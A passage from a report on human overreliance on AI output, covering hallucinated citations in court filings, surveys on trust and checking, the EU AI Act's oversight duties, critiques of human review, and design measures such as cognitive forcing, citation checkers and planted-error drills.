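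The decline, if real, may not mean that people have become more careful. Charlotin largely attributes it to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues' results don't contradict him, because their test ended with a model from late 2025. Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer who has learned from *Mata* to look up every case will find that the cited cases exist, and both the lawyer and the judge have to read them to discover the error.

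### People without lawyers

Warnings aimed at lawyers could not have prevented most of the recorded cases. People representing themselves account for about 59% of Charlotin's American entries, and Lee puts their share of 100 British entries at 64%, compared with 18% for lawyers. Courts have observed that such people often don't know AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts' instructions for people without lawyers do not mention AI or hallucinations. They give a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example.

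Many of these people are probably new to the courts, as new geneticists were to Excel's date conversions. People without lawyers brought about 11% of federal civil cases for decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Shah and Levy. Georgetown Law points out that household debt and cuts in federal enforcement could also have driven people to sue on their own. But Cohen-Sasson looked at free-form complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil-rights cases and one other large category, and found signs of AI drafting in a net 13.9% of those filed after ChatGPT's release. The flagged complaints contained more citations than the others and came disproportionately from people who had not appeared in the sample before.

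A first-time litigant may know that chatbots make mistakes without suspecting that a case with a name, a date and a page number could be made up. First-time litigants also usually lack access to commercial legal databases, which makes citations harder for them to check. Free databases are incomplete, so a case missing from them may still be real.

### Lawyers' reasons

Lawyers are a better test because the warnings were meant for them. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

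Lawyers in small and solo practices may have less time and fewer colleagues to check their work, but the figures don't show that they are more careless than lawyers at large firms. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by such practices, so their lawyers might account for most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to file a false citation. She did not compare their share of the cases with their share of court filings.

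Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood, despite all the publicity, that AI tools can be inaccurate. Others blamed heavy caseloads, junior colleagues or support staff, illness or caring for relatives. Liu and colleagues cite several cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers said they had lacked the time to check carefully. These lawyers were all hoping to avoid punishment, which gave any who knew the risk a reason to claim ignorance. It is unclear how many did so.

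Lack of time is a poor excuse for not looking up a case. Suppose a lawyer files ten citations from GPT-5.1, with a 49% chance that at least one is bad. Looking up all ten takes ten minutes, worth $40. If a court or opponent notices a bad citation only 10% of the time, and being caught costs $3,000, the check saves an expected $147 (0.49 × 0.1 × $3,000). The $3,000 is the median of the dollar amounts Vaquill found in 158 lawyer cases. Most cases involved no such payment, but a lawyer who is caught also loses credibility, and the client may lose the argument. Reading all ten cases closely enough to catch a false quotation might take ten minutes each, or $400 in total, which the risk of a fine alone would not justify, though the harm to the client and the court could.

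Some lawyers knew about the danger. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one who led his own firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had trained over 200 staff members and had a policy on using AI. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

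Lawyers may also have learned to distrust ChatGPT but not other products. Vaquill found 117 lawyer cases in which the AI tool was named, and roughly 30 to 40 of them involved a tool sold to lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. People can also use AI without seeking it out. A senior prosecutor in Britain cited an imaginary case that reportedly came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Someone searching the web might not think of a warning about chatbots.

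### Repeat offenders and the effect of sanctions

Lawyers whom a court has already caught should be the least likely to file another invented case if awareness is enough to prevent it. Five lawyers account for 12 of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample. Four of them had two cases each, and one had four. The lawyer with four cases had them all within 30 days, so he may have filed some of the documents before anyone complained about the first.

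In other cases, lawyers clearly repeated the mistake after learning of it. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer cited 23 fake cases, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake citations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who repeated the mistake after promising not to. In June 2026 Masnick reported on Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group, caught citing fake cases, had filed a corrected brief with more of them. These lawyers had received about the most specific warning possible, one about their own work, but such cases don't show how often lawyers repeat the mistake. Most of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared only once. They may have learned from the mistake,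 or they may have repeated it without being caught.

Sanctions have become harsher in some courts. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his use of AI. Other courts have been lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of false citations.

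Judges have justified larger penalties by saying that smaller ones failed to deter the conduct. Liu and colleagues agree that penalties have not deterred it as hoped, citing the growing number of cases. But there is no total to compare that number with, and judges see only the lawyers whom earlier penalties did not deter. A lawyer who read about a $5,000 fine and then checked every citation would not appear in the database. Pfefferkorn expected some lawyers to certify that they understood AI's unreliability and then file invented cases anyway, but hoped that wider awareness would eventually reduce the number of sanctioned lawyers.

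No study described here tests whether sanctions or warnings changed what lawyers do. New verification rules could make such a test possible, because courts adopt them at different times. Researchers could sample filings from courts with and without a rule, before and after it took effect, and look up every citation. Better AI models should reduce invented citations in both groups of courts, so a larger drop where the rule applied would be good evidence that it worked.

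## Opinion surveys: falling trust and rising use

Opinion polls cover ordinary users, most of whom will never take part in an experiment or file a document in court. The polls give good evidence that AI use has grown but much weaker evidence that trust has fallen, despite headlines such as The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Even a fall in trust would not show that people accept fewer wrong answers.

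### Repeated questions about trust

Five organisations have asked about trust in AI in more than one year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 US adults from March 19 to 23, 2026. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 US adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) draws on surveys the polling company ran with Bentley University. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed software developers for its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), and 33,244 of them answered the question on trust.

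| Survey | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | They can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| AP-NORC | They have little or no confidence that AI information is reliable and factual | About two-thirds (2024) | 49% (2026) |
| Stack Overflow | They trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% (2024) | 33% (2025) |
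| Gallup | They trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | They have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |

Only the first three questions are about accuracy, and the answers moved in different directions. Quinnipiac asked how often people thought they "can trust the information generated by AI". The one-point drop is well within the 3.3-point margin of error, and The Decoder acknowledged below its headline that the numbers were "virtually unchanged". Over the same 11 months, the share of adults who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% to 55%, so people became more pessimistic about AI in general while their trust in its information stayed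 about as low as before.

In the AP-NORC polls, both use of AI and trust in it rose between 2024 and 2026. Daily use of chatbots grew from 6% to 11% of adults, and use of AI search results from 7% to 15%. Fortune (2024) reported that about two-thirds of adults in the earlier poll had little or no confidence in AI's information, compared with 49% in 2026. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance could easily produce a difference of up to six points, but is very unlikely to produce one of 17. Still, only 9% of adults in the 2026 poll were extremely or very confident, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

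The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results are compatible if most of the improvement came before April 2025, when Quinnipiac first polled on the question. Greater confidence may be justified if the tools people use made fewer mistakes in 2026 than in 2024, so it doesn't necessarily mean people have forgotten that AI can be wrong.

### Software developers

Developers come closest to showing both falling trust and rising use. They also help test the effect of expertise, because they can often find an AI's mistakes by running its code. Their trust in AI's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Meanwhile, the share using AI tools grew from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Many developers had evidently seen errors themselves, since two-thirds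 complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

Some of the fall may come from changes in the survey. The neutral answer that Stack Overflow says it introduced in 2025 can't explain the rise in distrust, because it should draw people away from both trust and distrust. A change in who answered could matter more. In 2025 almost as many people answered the trust question as the question about use (33,662), so the result must include many of the 21.5% who did not use AI. If only 5% of those non-users trusted AI's accuracy, about 40% of users did, which is close to the overall figure of 43% for 2024. If few non-users answered the question in 2024, trust among users may have fallen only slightly.

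Experienced developers were more likely than people learning to code to use AI every day, even though they were slightly more likely to distrust its accuracy. Among those with more than 10 years' experience, 47% used it daily and 47% distrusted it, compared with 40% and 44% of learners.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) describes "a huge increase" in trust in AI, from 31% to more than 87%. That comparison is invalid because the question changed. In 2026, developers had to choose the statement that best described their trust in AI output at work, and 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose that statement a year later without changing their mind.

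The new question is more informative than the old one, however, because it asks when developers trust AI. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and just 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Most respondents thus described a sensible policy, though the survey can't show whether they follow it. They may not be typical developers either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that they chose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

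### Distrust of companies and governments

The last two questions in the table are about institutions. Someone may distrust businesses to use AI responsibly because they expect layoffs or misuse of personal data, and still believe that a chatbot usually gives the right answer. Gallup's other results suggest that opinions about AI's overall effects and about the quality of its advice can change independently. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), but the share who said AI is worse than humans at giving medical advice fell five points, and the share who said this about financial advice fell six.

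Pew's question about regulation has even less to do with accuracy. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. As ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) points out, the president was a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, which may explain both changes.

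Distrust of AI tools can reflect several worries. Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two-thirds of American AI users agreed with the statement in its title. Yet most people familiar with AI said they trusted it to be accurate, and Ipsos found that trust began to fail mainly over privacy. Many of those who distrusted the tools may have been worried about their data.

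### How new users change the averages

Pew found that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to ABC News. Pew reworded the question, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Growth this large can change average trust even if no existing user changes their mind.

In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), people who used AI more often were more likely to trust it. NORC asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025 how much they trust "the information provided by AI", and half said they had some or a lot of trust. The figure was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among those who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trusted AI may also have been quicker to take it up.

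Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. If new users had come to trust AI as much as existing users with the same habits, overall trust would have risen from about 43% to 50%. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its figures can't show whether this happened.

In a survey of users alone, trust can fall because people who trust AI less than existing users start using it. Suppose 100 of 200 adults use AI, and 70 of the users and 30 of the non-users trust it. Then 40 of the non-users start using it, of whom 20 trust it. Trust among users falls from 70% to 64% (90 of 140), and trust among non-users falls from 30% to 17% (10 of 60). Overall trust is still 50% because nobody has changed their mind.

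Researchers can avoid this problem by questioning the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 US adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, retaining 93% of the first group. Unlike the longer-running surveys, it found that AI use had fallen. The share of adults who had used AI almost every day in the past month dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays may explain some of the change, and a four-month dip doesn't undo two years of growth. Asking a panel like this about AI errors, trust and checking could show whether the people who learned about errors were the ones who became more careful.

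### General distrust and the answer on the screen

People can have low trust in AI and still accept almost everything it produces. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 70% of the time would probably tell Quinnipiac that they trust it "only some of the time". For that person, the $5 check from the earlier examples, which finds 80% of errors, is worth making only when accepting a wrong answer would cost more than about $21 (5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8)). When a mistake would cost less, they have good reason to accept the answer unchecked. Trust can also fall without any clear change in what people believe, as happened when participants read a lesson about AI errors before a misleading article on economics.

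People can use AI heavily and still judge it carefully. Fortune spoke to Jim Duggan, a businessman in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said. A pollster would count him as a frequent user who distrusts AI, but his behavior was consistent, because he used it where he could judge the result himself and avoided it where he thought it unreliable. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that about a third of developers who use AI daily do so for at least four hours, though some of them may test every piece of code and others none.

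### What people say about checking

Questions about checking AI output measure overreliance more directly than questions about trust, but their wording matters just as much. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, is the largest survey to ask about checking and included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. TechInformed reports that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and dates the survey to between November 2024 and January 2025. UNLEASH (2025) reports that trust in AI had fallen from 63% in 2022 to 56%, so many employees were still failing to check AI output even as trust declined.

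The 66% who said they had relied on unchecked AI output could include both workers who skipped one check in a year and workers who never check anything, so the figure doesn't measure the share of output that goes unchecked. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of people who described their habits said they checked at least sometimes. The two results are compatible because anyone who checks some outputs and not others belongs in both groups. Some unchecked outputs may also have been drafts or suggestions for which accuracy hardly mattered.

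Many employees have learned about AI errors first-hand. Melbourne Business School reports that 59% of Australian employees who use AI have made mistakes in their work because of it, and 57% have relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. These figures don't show which came first, so some employees may have started checking after a mistake while others carried on as before.

In the Ipsos survey, 29% of AI users said they skip checking AI's work because they trust it. The other 71% may include people who skip checks for other reasons.

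In the six countries covered by Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), about a third of people who saw AI answers in search results said they consistently clicked through to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Half said they trusted the answers, but many said they verified information about health and politics elsewhere. If they do, they are right to check those subjects, because errors there can be harmful.

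In a later Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette. iMEdD Lab gives a figure of only 4% across 27 markets, but that is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. The two figures are consistent if about a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news.

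Learning that AI makes errors would not remove some people's reasons for not checking its answers. Only 20% of US adults told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Others feel able to judge for themselves. ABC News cites a 2026 survey by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false health information on chatbots. These confident users may know that chatbots make mistakes and still see no need to check.

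Confidence in spotting AI fakes can be misplaced. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell a real video or recording from an AI-generated fake, yet 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. The true share who have done so is probably higher, because people can't report fakes they never discovered.

### Reported and observed checking

People may check AI answers less than they say they do. When researchers watched students use Wikipedia, few verified it, though many said they should. Survey answers suggest that developers, too, value sources more than they consult them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% said that citing sources was at least somewhat important for trusting an AI answer, but only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where AI answers came from. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since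 developers can check in many other places or run the code.

Comparing surveys with click logs requires care because surveys count people, while logs usually count occasions. Suppose 42 of 100 chatbot users say they often click on sources. If each of those 42 does so for half of their answers and the others never do, a log would show clicks on 21% of answers. The two figures would be consistent, provided that half counts as "often". Even an accurate log would be an imperfect measure of checking, because people may open a source to read more about the topic without comparing it with the AI's answer, or verify the answer with a separate search without clicking on the source.

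The surveys also give little indication of whether people who know more about AI errors check its answers more. The closest measure is how much people say they know about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of those who said they knew a great deal trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50% compared with 31%). Feeling knowledgeable evidently doesn't make people distrust AI's answers, but people who know a lot about AI can still be unaware of where it fails.

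If a future survey found that people who know about AI errors check more, researchers would still have to establish whether the knowledge or the checking came first. People who check more frequently find more errors, so they would know more about them even if that knowledge had never changed their behavior.

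## Oversight that depends on sceptical users

Lawmakers and companies often rely on users to catch AI's mistakes. They tell users that the tool can be wrong, give them the power to overrule it, and hold them at least partly responsible for the errors that get through. The automation experiments and the trials of warnings suggest that such oversight will stop some errors but miss many.

### What the EU AI Act requires

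Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has unusually explicit rules on overreliance. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as some that officials use in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and some safety components of products. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" that people may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

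The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They note that it only requires providers to make awareness possible, and they see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to include a notice. Such a notice might achieve little, since nearly all of Skitka's students knew their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, under which providers would have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

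Courts would struggle to enforce either interpretation. One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, since an attentive person can also make a mistake, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at time stamps for signs of inattention. But more than half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis in the Berlin experiments had opened every reading they needed, so their records would have made them look diligent.

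The court would also have to establish that the output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example, taken from other researchers, in which the provider of a recruitment system treats its choices as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer might reasonably see no unfairness and accept the list.

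The awareness duty falls on providers, but employers control many of the causes of automation bias, including workload and training. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. An employer who gives reviewers enough time may therefore prevent more errors than a provider who improves the instructions. Under Article 26, organisations that deploy high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making those people aware of automation bias, but Article 26 doesn't mention it.

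The Act could also lead reviewers to rely on AI too little. It names no bias other than overreliance, so a provider worried about a fine has a reason to encourage reviewers to reject more outputs, whether or not they are correct. The harm from rejecting correct outputs would fall on the organisation using the system and the people whose cases it decides, rather than on the provider.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific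 level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies.

A company can probably meet the new duty by offering a suitable course, without checking whether staff can then spot a wrong answer. The old wording was stronger, but it too concerned what staff knew, not how many errors they accepted. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which would surely have satisfied either version, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores.

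The amendment also postponed Article 14, mainly because technical standards were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, original wording | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy, current wording | 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

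Even after those dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. Most everyday chatbot use falls outside Article 14, so someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule at home has only the company's own warnings to go by.

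### Two rulings on who answers for an error

Courts have begun to decide how much legal weight such warnings carry. *Walters v. OpenAI* began when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The summary included a false claim that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a state judge in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial.

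The judge reasoned that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and a message that it couldn't open the link Riehl gave it. Riehl also had his own information about the lawsuit, and he testified that he hadn't believed the accusation. But the judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm, so the company would probably have won even without the warnings.

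The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did believe the chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Blanchard and colleagues explain that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible even though the correct policy was elsewhere on the website.

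The rulings are consistent with each other. Defamation depends partly on how a reader would understand a statement, and Riehl had not believed the one in his case. Moffatt had relied on a company's description of its own policy and had no particular reason to doubt it. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere. Riehl's experience fits the evidence from calculators and sat-nav, where people noticed errors that conflicted with something they already knew. His case doesn't show that the same warnings would have protected a reader who knew nothing about the lawsuit.

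Making companies pay for their chatbots' errors gives them a reason to prevent those errors, but it still depends on users finding out. Suppose a chatbot misleads 200 customers a year and each loses $650. If all of them claimed, the company would owe $130,000 and have good reason to fix the chatbot, but it would owe only $2,600 if 2% discovered the error and bothered to claim. Liability has an advantage over warnings because it can work even if customers discover the error after acting on it, and a few successful claims may lead the company to correct the answer for everyone.

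### Green's objection to human oversight

Governments were already relying on human reviewers before the AI Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidelines. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if there is "meaningful human review".

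Green points out that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Green also argues that the policies can therefore give officials a false sense of security. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch an algorithm's errors, they may approve one that they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

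Some invented numbers show how both problems can arise. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions with an algorithm. A reviewer overrules 40% of its wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones.

| | Algorithm wrong in 5% of cases | Algorithm wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without a reviewer | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer corrects | 200 | 800 |
| Right decisions the reviewer overturns | 475 | 400 |
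| Wrong decisions after review | 775 | 1,600 |

The reviewer increases errors with the better algorithm, because a reviewer with these habits reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong in more than about 11% of cases. The reviewer improves on the worse algorithm, but 16% of the final decisions are still wrong. If the agency's staff had been getting 12% of decisions wrong on their own, the agency would have done better not to adopt the algorithm. This is the danger Green has in mind, because the promise of human review may have persuaded the agency to adopt it.

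One reply is that informed people do catch some errors. Skitka's students rejected more than half of the aid's wrong instructions after a short lesson on overreliance, and very experienced radiologists correctly rated 45% of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. If an agency is going to use an algorithm anyway, a reviewer who stops 800 of 2,000 errors is worth having. Wrongly jailing someone may also be so much worse than wrongly releasing someone that a reviewer who prevents a few wrongful jailings is valuable despite making more mistakes overall.

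Records of past failures can't show how often reviewers catch errors. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs classify 1,339 incidents from a public database, and they counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of these incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. Errors that a reviewer caught in time would mostly be missing from the database, as they are from Charlotin's list of court cases.

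Another reply is that somebody has to answer for a decision. A person who loses a benefit should be able to explain their circumstances to someone with the power to change the result. Green accepts much of this, and acknowledges that officials need discretion because rules can't anticipate every case. But a reviewer who can hear an appeal may not notice errors when nobody complains. The agency itself can also answer for its decisions, as Air Canada had to for its chatbot, without blaming its most junior employee.

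Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would take time, and agencies might choose evidence that suits them, but they would at least have to test the reviewer and the algorithm together.

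Testing the algorithm alone can be misleading. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used LLMs to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. The LLMs did better alone than the people who used them, and those people did no better than others who used their usual resources.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Excel turned some gene names into dates, and renaming those genes protected even researchers who had never heard of the problem. Few AI errors can be fixed so simply, but designers can make AI answers easier to check or harder to accept without thinking.

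Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its suggestion. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People in these three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

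However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same research for the finding that people who enjoy it less are more likely to overrely on AI. The designs may therefore be least effective for the people most prone to overreliance.

People who have already made a decision may also reject good advice, as participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets usually did when the AI correctly contradicted them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk of underreliance and the extra mental effort as drawbacks of cognitive forcing. People who decide first also have to do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save them. That may be acceptable for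 a radiologist looking for cancer, but hardly for someone who wants a summary of a long email. A person who knows nothing about the subject can't decide first at all.

### Sources and explanations

Showing where an answer came from takes less of the user's time. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested answers with and without sources and explanations. They found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, but explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People also rated answers with explanations more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions about them.

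The checking rule from the start of the report, p × L × d > c, may explain why the two have different effects. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, a check cost $5 but prevented an expected loss of only $3.20, so it wasn't worth making. If a link to the exact passage cuts the cost to $1, checking becomes worthwhile, even if the user is no more sceptical. An explanation doesn't make checking cheaper, and a persuasive one may lead the user to think an error is less likely.

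An AI's explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model actually reached its answer, which can give users unjustified confidence (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). But explanations sometimes help. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, presumably because the contradiction alerted them to the error.

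Sources help only if people open them. Few Wikipedia readers click on its references, and people in another experiment mistook well-referenced hoaxes for genuine articles. A chatbot that lists five real but irrelevant sources could mislead users in the same way. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the relevant passage beside the claim, so users can compare the two without leaving the page.

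### Automatic citation checks

Software can check some kinds of answers even when the user doesn't doubt them. A program like Charlotin's, for example, can look up every legal citation in a database. Suppose 1,000 citations include 60 invented ones, and the program flags 57 of those and 19 real cases that are missing from its database. At a minute each, a lawyer can check the 76 flagged citations in about an hour and a quarter, instead of spending almost 17 hours on all 1,000.

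Three invented cases would still get through. More seriously, confirming that a case exists does not catch false quotations or misstated law. Software can compare a quotation with the original text, but checking whether the lawyer has described a ruling fairly is harder to automate.

Lawyers might also become less careful once the program has approved a document, as good writers seem to have done with Word's spelling checker. A program that reports only what it has confirmed, such as "this case exists", may be safer than one that marks the whole citation as correct. Even so, courts could run such a check on every filing, which would protect them both from lawyers who have never heard of hallucinations and from those who know the risk but don't check.

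### Planting errors to test reviewers

None of these measures shows an organisation how many errors its reviewers miss. One way to find out is to put deliberate mistakes in AI advice and test whether people recognise them, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes. Airport X-ray machines already do something similar by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener notices.

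To study how people behave when they overrely on an LLM, Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in its answers. Their 77 participants used the LLM to answer quiz questions, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who let more of the misinformation into their work often copied whole sections and skipped careful reading at the start. Some hesitated and asked the LLM follow-up questions, but accepted the misinformation anyway. Those who were less misled tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted.

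Copying and pasting is best treated as a clue to overreliance, which an employer would still need planted errors to measure. People may copy more when they have good reason to trust an answer, and these participants had been told to use the LLM and had too little time to work without it.

Measuring one person's performance takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. Pooling results from a whole department would give a more precise figure, which is often sufficient to show whether the department's oversight works.

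Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to keep checking. In the earlier example of an aid that failed once in 500 cases, a check cost $1 and prevented an expected loss of only $0.16. Suppose the organisation plants one error in every 50 cases, and missing any error costs the reviewer the equivalent of $100. A check is then worth $1.76 to the reviewer, so checking every case is worthwhile. Over 500 cases, however, the organisation still spends $500 on checks to prevent an expected $80 of real losses. The arrangement makes sense only where a real error would do much more harm, as in medicine or aviation.

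The Berlin experiments offer some evidence that this could work, since people who had seen the aid fail were better at catching the same kind of failure later. But the improvement didn't extend to other kinds of failure, so organisations would have to plant each kind of error that matters. If a reviewer accepted a planted error, the organisation would also have to withdraw it before it reached a patient or customer. And if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the results will make reviewers look better than they are.

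### Approving what an AI agent does

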